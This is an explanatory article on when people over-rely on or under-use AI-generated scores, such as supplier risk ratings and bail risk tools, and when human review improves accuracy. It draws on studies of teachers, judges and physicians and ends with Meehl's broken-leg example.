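# Over-reliance on AI-generated scores in organisational decisions, and when human review helps

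## What an AI-generated score is and what it means to rely on one too much

An AI-generated score is a number or grade that a model gives to a person, company or case, and that someone uses to make a decision. Judges see such scores when deciding whom to detain before trial, lenders when considering loans, and employers when sorting applications. Purchasing departments use them to choose suppliers, and investors use them to choose companies. Often a person examines the score and can change the outcome before it takes effect. Many organisations count on this step, called human review, to catch the model's errors. Over-reliance means that the reviewer accepts a wrong score.

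### From company records to a purchasing decision

Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells data about businesses, produces a Supplier Evaluation Risk Rating. The rating gives the probability that a business will stop operating or seek relief from its creditors within the next 12 months, on a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 is the highest risk. The inputs include the firm's finances, number of employees, industry and region, any lawsuits, liens and past bankruptcies, and its record of paying other firms. A statistical model compares these facts with the history of other companies to produce the rating.

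Some of these models now use machine learning. According to Altares' *Updated US Failure Score v8 for US Companies*, the newest version of a related score uses gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Workday, which makes business software, lets its customers display the supplier rating in each supplier's profile, where the buyer sees a single digit among the supplier's other details but not how it was calculated.

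A grade becomes a recommendation only when somebody chooses a cut-off, such as rejecting anything graded 7 or worse, and the choice matters a good deal. Dun & Bradstreet's *The D&B Viability Rating Quick Guide* (2013) gives projected figures for a similar nine-grade score, which estimates the chance that an American firm will go out of business within a year. The figures are old, but they show how a cut-off works.

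| Grades flagged | Share of all firms flagged | Share of failures caught | Share of flagged firms that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 only | 1% | 3% | 65% |
| 8 and 9 | 8% | 27% | 44% |
| 7 to 9 | 23% | 55% | 33% |
| 6 to 9 | 53% | 83% | 21% |

If a buyer has 1,000 suppliers who resemble the firms in that database, about 140 of them will fail within the year. A cut-off at grade 7 flags 230 firms, of which roughly 76 will fail and 154 will still be trading. It misses another 64 or so failures among the remaining 770 firms. A stricter or looser cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the right choice depends on what it costs to lose a sound supplier compared with being stranded by a failing one. The buyer has information about those costs that the model lacks.

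A reviewer then makes the final decision. Suppose a gasket maker has grade 8 and the recommendation is "reject". As the reviewer, the purchasing manager can accept the recommendation, or override it and sign the contract.

### Scores that events can check, and scores that they cannot

Twelve months later the gasket maker has either gone out of business or it hasn't. A loan default and a missed court date work the same way: the model predicts an event, and in time people can observe whether it happened. (Not always, admittedly. A borrower whom the bank turned away never gets the chance to default on that loan.)

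No event can show whether a sustainability grade was right. How much carbon emissions should count against working conditions is a matter of convention, and two raters with different conventions can grade the same company differently without either making a mistake. Ratings of a job applicant's "merit" depend on convention in much the same way. A reviewer can still find plain mistakes in such ratings, such as a wrong emissions figure, but correcting every figure does not produce a grade that everyone must accept.

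Most research on reliance uses tasks whose answers can be checked. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers have mostly tested measures of reliance on classification tasks with a fixed correct answer. The definitions below also work only where somebody can eventually establish what the right answer was.

### The four ways a review can end

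A probability is hard to call right or wrong in a single case. If a firm with a 42% chance of failure survives, the 42% may have been perfectly sound. A recommendation is easier to judge, because "reject" either fits what later happened or doesn't. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, sort reviewed decisions into four cases on this basis:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
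|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| Recommendation is wrong | Over-reliance | Useful override |

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers rely too much on recommendations, so it can't replace the table. Even reviewers who accept 95% of recommendations may not be rubber-stamping them. Schoeffer and colleagues take a model that is right in seven cases out of ten and a reviewer who accepts seven recommendations out of ten. If she accepts the seven right ones and overrides the three wrong ones, every final decision is correct. If she instead overrides three of the right ones and accepts the three wrong ones, only four of the ten final decisions are correct. With the same 70% acceptance rate, final accuracy can therefore be anything from 40% to 100%.

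If 70% of an AI's recommendations are right, a reviewer who cannot tell the right ones from the wrong ones, and accepts 70% of each, would on average get 58% of decisions correct (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3). She would do better by accepting every recommendation, which would get 70% correct.

A good reviewer has to accept more of a model's recommendations when the model is more accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if a model is right 90% of the time, a reviewer must accept more than 80% of its recommendations to have any chance of improving on it. An acceptance rate of 95% could therefore come from careless clicking or from excellent judgement, and an organisation can tell which only by checking the outcomes.

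Researchers disagree about what counts as over-reliance. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten counted every wrong recommendation that a person accepted, and another ten also considered what the person had decided before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes the narrower view that over-reliance occurs only when a person who was right at first switches to follow wrong advice. If the person and the AI agreed from the start, researchers cannot infer reliance. The narrow count better isolates the psychological effect of the advice, but organisations rarely record a first decision, so they can usually make only the broad count. That count includes some errors that the reviewer would have made without any score.

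Counting errors case by case can also lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose a model is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a reviewer working alone is right in 70. Working with the model, she is right in 87, because she accepts nine of the ten wrong recommendations and overrides four of the 90 right ones. Counted case by case, over-reliance is her main problem, with nine errors against four from under-reliance. Yet if she had accepted every recommendation, she would have been right in 90. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point to this contradiction in published experiments and propose a different definition of reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

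Guo and colleagues look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree. They measure how often the person goes with the AI and compare this rate with that of an ideal decision-maker, who has the same information and uses it perfectly. A higher rate than the ideal is over-reliance and a lower rate is under-reliance. A person can also follow the AI at the ideal rate but in the wrong cases, and they count that loss separately, as a failure to tell good advice from bad. This distinction matters in practice because telling a reviewer to be more sceptical changes how often she overrides the AI, but may not improve her choice of cases.

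### Automation bias

Over-reliance describes the result of following a wrong score, however the person came to follow it. The manager may have checked the gasket maker's accounts carefully, found that they agreed with the score, and still been wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself, is one way of reaching that result.

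Over-reliance leads to two types of error. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong output despite other evidence, or without looking for any. For example, the manager drops a supplier because of a grade of 9, though newer accounts on her desk show that the firm has recovered. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, the supplier has a grade of 2, so the manager never opens an email from its warehouse reporting three late deliveries.

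The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in the 1990s, in work for NASA. In *Automation*, she describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task, responding to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when an event occurred and what to do. The aid stayed silent on six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed the wrong instruction an average of 3.92 times out of six, even though they had learned beforehand that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not.

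Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid prevented more errors than it caused. This was a joystick task with undergraduates, so its error rates are a poor guide to those in purchasing or lending, but both kinds of error are widespread. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals.

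Automation bias is easy to confuse with trust. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person does with its output. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure or a lack of self-confidence can make people follow a system they doubt. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) reports that some public officials used an algorithm despite misgivings, while others trusted one and did not use it. The paper somewhat blurs this distinction by calling automation bias an "attitude" of blind trust. Skitka's students followed the aid into error even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

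Bias in the model is different from automation bias. If a supplier score systematically rates young firms as riskier than they are, the data or the method is at fault, whether or not anyone defers to the score. Automation bias is a problem in how a person handles the output, and it can do damage even when the model is unbiased.

### What the person and the model each contribute

When a person with the AI does better than the person alone, the result is augmentation. Complementarity is harder to reach: the two together must do better than either alone. The reviewer with 87 correct decisions shows the difference. She improved on her own 70, so the model augmented her, but she fell short of the model's 90. Guo and colleagues note that many experiments end this way. (Usage varies a little. Schoeffer and colleagues speak of complementarity whenever the final decisions are better than the AI's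 alone.)

A reviewer is most likely to add something when she has private information, meaning relevant facts that the model lacks. Dun & Bradstreet, for example, bases its rating on the data available to it and invites firms to send corrections and updates. A manager who visited a gasket factory last week and saw half the machines idle knows something that may not reach the database for months.

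Calibration is a property of the model alone. A probability score is calibrated if its stated chances match how often the event occurs. In the 2013 guide, Dun & Bradstreet projected that 27% of firms with grade 7 would go out of business within a year. If about 270 of every 1,000 such firms did, the score was calibrated at that grade; if 400 did, it made those firms look safer than they were. A calibrated score may still not help a buyer choose between suppliers. If a model gave every firm the average chance of 14%, it would be calibrated, but the buyer could not use it to tell which firms to avoid.

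### Weight on advice

Accepting and overriding are all-or-nothing. Many judgements are not, and a manager who thinks a supplier fairly safe may become somewhat less sure after seeing a bad grade. For estimates on a scale, researchers measure how far the person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the manager first puts the gasket maker's chance of failure at 10%. She then sees grade 8, which means 42% in the 2013 table, and revises her estimate to 34%. She has moved 24 of the 32 points between 10% and 42%, so her weight on advice is 24 ÷ 32, or 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the score and 1 if she had adopted it. It would be negative if she had moved away from the score, and above 1 if she had gone past it.

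The weight also shows how precise the manager thinks the advice is compared with her own estimate. In the simple averaging model of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), giving advice a weight of w means treating it as w ÷ (1 − w) times as precise as one's own first estimate. At 0.75, she acts as though the score were three times as precise as her own judgement. That weight may be right if she knows little about the firm, but far too high if she has just examined its accounts.

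*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which family doctors moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. It adds that moving about halfway would generally be rational when the advice is well-meant and independent of one's own estimate. None of these figures marks the point where over-reliance begins, because the formula does not include the correct answer.

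It also works poorly when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the manager had started at 40% and ended at 45%, her weight on advice would be 2.5, even though she moved only five points. If she had started at 42%, the same figure as the advice, the formula would divide by zero.

For yes-or-no decisions, the nearest equivalent is the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their initial answer to match the AI's. Both measures need an answer that the person gave before seeing the advice. Experimenters asked for one in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. A buyer who sees the grade as soon as they open a supplier's profile never records a first estimate, so nobody can calculate either measure from ordinary purchasing records.

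## Why people defer to a score

A purchasing manager may accept a wrong AI-generated grade for a supplier because she started from that grade and adjusted too little. She may have skipped the check because the model is usually right, or accepted the grade because it matched her existing view of similar firms. Or she may have doubted the grade but followed it anyway, expecting less blame if things went wrong. Researchers have tested each of these explanations, mostly with teachers, students, civil servants and judges. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others, and several experiments found that people gave accurate scores too little weight.

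### The number already on the page

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to estimate close to that number, which psychologists call anchoring. Many review systems make this likely by showing staff the score first. In Catalonia, for example, a tool called RisCanvi predicts whether a prison inmate will reoffend, and staff see its assessment before they validate or change it. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, users agree with RisCanvi 96.8% of the time, and its assessment probably works as an anchor because they never have to state their own judgement. But users would also agree often with a very accurate tool, so the agreement rate alone can't show anchoring.

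An experiment can measure deference better if the researchers know the right answer. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. The mark was too harsh in one version, where four of the five answers were correct and the work deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the work deserved 2. The teachers had a checklist showing which answers were correct, so they could find the fair mark by counting.

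The researchers randomly assigned each teacher to see either the harsh or the lenient mark, and randomly labelled it as coming from a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. The researchers measured how far that mark was from the fair one.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Effect of the AI label, adjusted for teachers' characteristics |
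|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points too low | 1.4 | 1.6 | +0.3, significant |
| 3 points too high | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.1, not significant |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label in the adjusted estimate and about 14% larger in the raw averages. The result for lenient marks doesn't rule out an effect, because its margin of error includes one as large as the effect for harsh marks. Still, when Goulas and colleagues analysed harsh and lenient marks together, the label's effect differed significantly between the two.

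The suggested mark itself probably influenced teachers more than who they thought had given it. Teachers who thought a colleague had done the grading also corrected the mark by much less than they should have, even though working out the full correction required only counting. But nobody in the experiment graded the same work without a suggested mark, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining error came from anchoring and how much from the teachers' own marking habits.

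The teachers corrected less of the error in a harsh mark when it came from the algorithm than when it came from the colleague, even though they distrusted AI. After grading, they rated the source of the mark on ability, fairness, intent and other qualities, using a scale from −5 to +5. They rated the algorithm far less favourably than the colleague, with differences of around two points when the mark was lenient. When asked whether they would be willing to let AI grade, they gave an average answer of −1.

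Goulas and colleagues suggest that people defer to a grader they think less of because strictness looks like competence. The gap in rated ability between the colleague and the AI was smaller when the mark was harsh, and the researchers' statistical analysis linked about 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability. This explanation is less well supported than the main result. It depends on the AI label having raised perceived competence in the harsh version, but teachers rated the AI below the colleague in both versions. They also gave those ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying that choice.

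The effect appeared among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who described themselves as good with technology. It was close to zero among teachers who were older, less qualified or less technical, although some of these estimates overlap. An organisation that picks its most technically confident staff as reviewers may therefore not catch more errors.

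A checklist makes this review unusually easy, and each teacher marked only one exercise, in return for a €0.50 donation to charity. Real marking is more ambiguous and tiring, which could increase deference or lead teachers to rely more on their own judgement.

### Less effort when the aid is usually right

Anchoring can affect someone who is trying hard, but people may also defer to a score because they stop trying. Skitka and her colleagues argued in their 1999 report of the flight-task experiment that most people take the easiest mental route, and that an automated aid makes this route more attractive. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports Skitka's further suggestion that people may treat the computer as a member of the team and slack off, much as they clap less loudly in a group than alone.

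The students' questionnaires partly support this. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission and commission errors. But Skitka also found that students with the aid reported trying just as hard as students without it and finding the task just as difficult, so if they were making less effort, they didn't notice.

Nor did a second person help. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka compared people working alone with crews of two, in which both members were responsible for monitoring the instruments. The crews made no fewer errors of either kind. (Teaching students about these errors did reduce the number of wrong instructions that they followed, but not the number of events that they missed.)

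Professional pilots did no better in simulated flights described by Aviation Today, in which they received a false message reporting an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators that could confirm or contradict the message. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down, yet on a questionnaire afterwards they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

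Even sensible people have a reason to defer to an accurate score, since checking it takes attention and rarely turns up an error. A reviewer who checks carefully will soon find something to correct if the model is wrong in one case out of four, but most of her checking changes nothing if it is wrong in one case out of 20. In Dell'Acqua's formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less incentive to stay attentive as the AI improves, so a better algorithm can produce worse joint decisions than a weaker one.

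To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications for the applicants' mathematical ability, which was not obvious from the applications. A random subset of the recruiters received algorithmic recommendations. The writer Ethan Mollick, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), says that recruiters with the high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or none.

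People often cite the experiment as proof that good AI makes reviewers worse. Collins reasonably asks whether it might be better if reviewers did stop paying attention. The experiment's well-known comparison is between groups of recruiters, not between recruiters and the algorithm alone. If the better algorithm beat every group, an organisation would have done best by accepting its recommendations without review, and the inattentive recruiters' mistake would be that they still interfered. The paper dates from 2022 and Skitka's work from the 1990s, so neither is strong evidence of how often people miss the errors of current models. But the incentive that Dell'Acqua describes should get stronger as models improve.

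### Advice that fits what the reviewer already thinks

Effort and anchoring would make a reviewer defer to any score, but a person may instead accept the scores that match her existing views and dispute the rest. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) call this selective adherence in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*. They mainly asked whether officials would follow a high-risk prediction more readily when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped minority. They also expected this bias to be stronger with an algorithm than with a human adviser, because the algorithm's apparent neutrality could help officials justify acting on a prejudice.

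Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. The first had 605 participants, all ordinary citizens, in a setting where citizens can act as decision-makers. Each participant received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. The researchers expected participants to follow the algorithm more than the expert, but found no evidence that they did.

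A repeat of the test with 904 more citizens also varied the ethnic background of the person the prediction was about. Again, participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from an expert. They followed the advice more often when it matched a stereotype, but this effect was about the same for both sources.

The last experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, came shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to predict risk, and their decisions had discriminated against minorities. The researchers found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the earlier participants were citizens rather than civil servants, so the experiment cannot isolate the scandal's effect.

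Null results on automation bias do not necessarily show that people resist wrong scores. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm more than they follow an equally wrong human expert. If participants deferred to both equally often, the test would find no automation bias, even if many of them had ignored the contrary evidence. Such a result may offer little reassurance to an organisation about to give its reviewers a score, because those reviewers would otherwise have had no expert's prediction at all.

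### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who sees or suspects an error may still have good reasons to accept the score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. It describes judges who, under heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, selectively cited risk scores in pretrial hearings to justify harsh decisions.

A reform in Kentucky can be used to measure how many decisions this changes, which interviews cannot show, because the state added recommendations to a score that judges already had. In 2011 Kentucky was using a checklist that gave each defendant up to 24 points for the risk of failing to appear in court or being arrested again before trial. A court officer phoned the judge, described the case and could mention whether the risk was low, moderate or high. The judge then decided within minutes whether to require money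 for the defendant's release.

From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for all defendants who scored fewer than 14 points, which counted as low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The scoring method stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses the reform to separate two ways in which a recommendation could work. It could inform judges about risk, but they already had access to the risk levels, so on this account their decisions should not have changed. Or it could change what a mistake costs them. Albright's model compares two expected costs for the judge:

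money bail: chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost to the judge of detaining someone

release without money: chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a judge assigns a burden of 1 to a defendant being jailed and 4 to being blamed for misconduct after release. Money bail would leave the defendant in jail half the time, and the chance of misconduct after release is 20%. The judge's expected burden is then 0.5 for money bail and 0.8 for release, so she demands money bail. If a recommendation to release the defendant halves the blame, the expected burden of release falls to 0.4, and she chooses release even though her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

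Albright analysed about 131,000 cases. Around 90% fell into the low and moderate groups, but before the reform judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones before and after June 2011, and found that lenient decisions rose by about 50%. This overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% among marginal cases, those just below the cut-off for high risk.

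Another check covered only people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a score to see that they are low risk, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

These results fit the idea that recommendations protect judges from blame, but they do not prove it. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and some judges may have followed it because they thought they should, not because they feared blame. Albright's more direct evidence is anecdotal, such as the calls to remove a Milwaukee prosecutor after a low bail that critics thought inconsistent with the defendant's risk assessment. In an earlier draft, from March 2024, Albright also found that Black defendants gained less from the lenient recommendation than white defendants with the same risk score, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded to it less. Albright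 suggests that judges in more racially mixed places expected less political protection from following it.

Kentucky's judges also often departed from the recommendations, even though the recommendations changed many decisions. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* calculates that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by only four. That figure includes defendants who paid to be released, so it does not contradict Albright's estimate, which covers only release without money.

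Elections also change the consequences of a mistake without changing the score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges before and after competitive partisan elections. Their data cover 38,953 cases and 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. The algorithm recommended detention in a fifth of cases, but judges released 67% of those defendants. Just before an election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to detain defendants the algorithm had flagged. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

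These judges probably deferred more because releasing a flagged defendant had become dangerous to their careers for a few months, not because they briefly came to believe in the algorithm. But they may have become tougher on the riskiest defendants regardless of the score, and 17 judges is a small group. Angelova and colleagues found hardly any change in misconduct before trial from the extra deference, even though NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports, from related research, that most judges do no better than the algorithm when they use their own discretion.

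### The reassurance of being able to step in

The possibility of human review can make people more willing to use a score. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Zurich, most of them students, to predict how American high-school pupils had done in a national mathematics test. Participants saw a short profile of each pupil and chose whether to take a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers chose almost identical recommendations and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average.

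When choosing the algorithm meant handing the prediction over completely, participants chose it 66% of the time. Participants who could adjust its recommendation before submitting it chose the algorithm seven percentage points more often. They were also more confident in their final predictions, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41.

Their confidence was misplaced, because their changes made the predictions slightly less accurate on average. Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not simply accepting what they were given. Predictions missed the pupil's true rank by an average of 18.0 percentile points in the group that could make adjustments, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not.

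The reviewers also did less to correct the largest errors, where an organisation would need them most. Sele and Chugunova looked separately at the quarter of recommendations with the largest errors, which were off by at least 26 points. Participants adjusted 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others, and their adjustments were smaller (9.6 points against 11.3). This may be because the largest errors occurred when a pupil did much better or worse than the profile suggested, and participants saw only that same profile. They also weren't told how accurate they had been, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes.

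Something similar could happen when a company adopts a supplier score. Managers who would refuse to let a model reject suppliers by itself may agree if a buyer has to approve each rejection. The buyer's approval then makes the score acceptable, whether or not it improves the decisions. Most of the Zurich participants wanted a person in this role. They were asked how often a human should monitor important algorithmic decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), and their average answer was 75.

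### When people give a score too little weight

In apparent contrast to this deference, people also tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is better than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Sele and Chugunova point out that the aversion in that work depended on feedback, since people who had not seen how the algorithm performed were either indifferent to it or preferred it. In later experiments, Dietvorst's team found that people became more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts slightly, and the Zurich experiment produced the same pattern.

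In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described "algorithm appreciation". In one of their experiments, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's advice over another person's. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Dietvorst's participants decided whether to use the algorithm at all, whereas Logg's participants in that experiment chose between two advisers. People tend to discount any advice relative to their own opinion, so someone who prefers an algorithm's advice to another person's can still prefer their own judgment to the algorithm's. Sele and Chugunova add that Logg's algorithm was almost perfect, which may explain why it was more popular than theirs.

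Unlike either line of work, a recent experiment with doctors shows how much weight the advice deserved. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians, from more than a fifth of the country's clinics, about hypothetical patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each of six patients, the physician first estimated the chance of an infection, then saw a test result and estimated again.

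In this part of the survey, each physician saw only one type of result. Half of the design used a urine dipstick, a cheap test that every general practitioner knows, and the other half used an AI tool that drew on both the dipstick and the patient's medical history. The researchers gave both the same accuracy, with each flagging 80% of infected patients and clearing 60% of uninfected patients. A rational physician should have responded to both in the same way.

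Huang and colleagues found that a dipstick result moved physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, while an AI result moved them by 41% less. Much of the difference came from physicians who ignored the AI. The researchers classed 34.1% of the AI group as non-adopters because they changed their estimates by less than three points for most patients. In the dipstick group, 6.7% did the same.

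Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the correct response. With the stated accuracy, a positive result doubles the odds of infection (80% ÷ 40%) and a negative result cuts them to a third (20% ÷ 60%). The averages below are calculated for a physician who starts at 50% and updates at the rates Huang and colleagues estimated.

| Estimated chance of infection, starting from 50% | After a positive result | After a negative result |
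|---|---|---|
| Correct answer under Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Physicians with the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Physicians with the AI tool | 65% | 35% |

The physicians used the dipstick almost perfectly. With the AI tool, they fell short most after negative results, which should have reassured them most. Even those who did use the AI treated positive and negative results as equally informative. Huang and colleagues think the difference comes from training, because doctors learn early that a negative dipstick is good for ruling out an infection but have not been taught an equivalent rule for the AI. Physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to withdraw a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

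When explaining their reasoning in their own words, physicians who used the tool tended to mention its accuracy or the extra data behind it, while those who ignored it tended to express general scepticism or complain that they could not see how it worked. None mentioned liability. That would be surprising in the United States, but malpractice suits are very rare in Denmark, and compensation for injured patients there does not depend on blaming a doctor. Albright's explanation may not apply where mistakes carry little personal risk.

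The doctors in the survey gave too little weight to an AI result on its own, but they counted a dipstick result twice when the AI had already used it. In another part of the survey, each doctor saw three more patients with both an AI result and a dipstick result, which always agreed. The researchers told one group that the AI had not used the dipstick result, and told the other that it had. For the second group, the dipstick result added little or no information, so by Bayes' rule their estimates should have moved about 7.3 points less than the first group's. Both groups' estimates moved by almost the same amount.

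A buyer could easily do the same. Dun & Bradstreet's supplier rating already takes account of how promptly a firm pays its bills. If a manager sees a bad grade, looks up the firm's payment record and finds late payments, she may feel that she has confirmed the grade independently, although she has mostly rechecked one of its inputs.

### What decides which way people err

No experiment has varied all of these influences together, and the studies differ in their participants, tasks and stakes, so any account of what makes people defer to a score or not is partly guesswork. Still, some patterns recur across the studies.

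Whether people defer to a score depends partly on the alternative they have in mind. In the Zurich experiment the alternative was a stranger, and people clearly preferred the algorithm. In Denmark it was, in effect, a test that doctors had used throughout their careers, along with their own reading of the symptoms. An experienced credit officer with her own method will probably resist a new score more than a junior colleague who has none, and she will sometimes be wrong to resist it.

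Whether people see the score before making their own estimate may matter as much. The Greek teachers and the Zurich students started from a finished answer and could change it. The Danish physicians had to give their own estimate before seeing any result, so following the AI meant changing their own number. This may partly explain why the teachers left so much of the wrong mark in place while a third of the physicians barely changed their estimates. It can't be the whole explanation, because the dipstick group also gave an estimate first and then updated correctly.

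People tend to become averse to using an algorithm when they see it make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm fail, whereas the Zurich students, who preferred the algorithm, never learned how well it had performed. In many organisations, some errors are easier to see than others. A buyer who signs a contract with a failing supplier finds out, but one who turns away a sound supplier usually doesn't, so she rarely sees the mistakes she makes because a score was too low.

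Blame is often lopsided in the same direction. Kentucky's judges moved towards leniency once the law recommended it, so the Greek experiment does not show that people always defer to harsh scores. In both the Kentucky and election studies, judges moved towards the decision that had become easier to defend. For a buyer with a supplier graded 8, rejection is usually easier to defend. Following the grade protects her if the supplier would have failed, and does her no visible harm if it would have survived. This inference comes from bail courts, not from research on purchasing, but it gives a reason to expect more over-reliance on bad grades than on good ones.

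People who do the same job with the same tool vary widely in how often they follow its recommendations. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that when a risk tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, previous occupation and district helped predict who would follow it, but nothing the researchers could observe about the judges explained about half of the variation. A department's average acceptance rate can therefore hide one reviewer who accepts nearly everything and another who overrides nearly everything, and the two need different help.

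## When a human reviewer can make decisions more accurate

Human review makes decisions more accurate when it corrects more errors than it introduces. A reviewer who accepts nearly every score can barely improve on the model's accuracy, while one who overrides nearly every score discards most of the model's correct scores. Improving accuracy is harder when the model is already good, because the reviewer has few errors to correct and many correct scores to wrongly override.

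### The break-even condition

Suppose a score leads to the right recommendation in a share a of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong recommendations and overturns a share o of the right ones. For a yes-or-no decision:

accuracy after review = a − a·o + (1 − a)·c

The middle term is the accuracy that review loses, and the last term is the accuracy it gains. Review raises accuracy only if the gain is larger:

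(1 − a)·c > a·o

In an invented example, a purchasing department screens 1,000 suppliers with a score that is right 85% of the time, so it gets 850 right and 150 wrong. The purchasing manager corrects 40% of the errors, or 60. If she also overturns 4% of the right recommendations, she introduces 34 errors, and the department ends up with 26 more correct decisions than with the score alone. If she overturns 8%, she introduces 68 errors, and the department ends up with eight fewer. Her review improves accuracy only if she overturns fewer than 60 of the 850 right recommendations, or about 7%.

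Now suppose a better model is right 95% of the time, and the manager works as before. She still catches 40% of the errors, but there are only 50, so she corrects 20. Her review lowers accuracy if she overturns more than about 2% of the correct recommendations. At her old rate of 4%, she would overturn 38 of them, resulting in 18 more errors than if she had accepted every recommendation.

| Accuracy of the score | Errors per 1,000 | Errors corrected if c = 40% | Break-even o |
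|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 120 | 17% |
| 85% | 150 | 60 | 7% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 2% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

The table shows only how little room for mistakes an accurate score leaves her. In practice, her habits would probably change as the scores improved. She might override them less often, which would lower o. She might also pay less attention, as Dell'Acqua's model predicts, and the errors that remain in good scores may be harder to spot. Either would lower c.

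Put more simply, review helps only if more than half of the overrides are right, because each right override adds one correct decision and each wrong one removes one. The reviewer in the first section who got 87 decisions right with a 90% accurate model had overridden five recommendations, only one of them correctly.

This arithmetic counts every error equally, even though a failed supplier and a lost sound one rarely cost a buyer the same.

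### Broken legs and imagined exceptions

A human reviewer can improve on a formula by knowing a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, even if the formula is generally more accurate. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example, which is described in the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*. A formula gives someone a 90% chance of going to the cinema, but a clinician knows that this person has just broken a leg. The clinician should override the formula because it doesn't account for broken legs.

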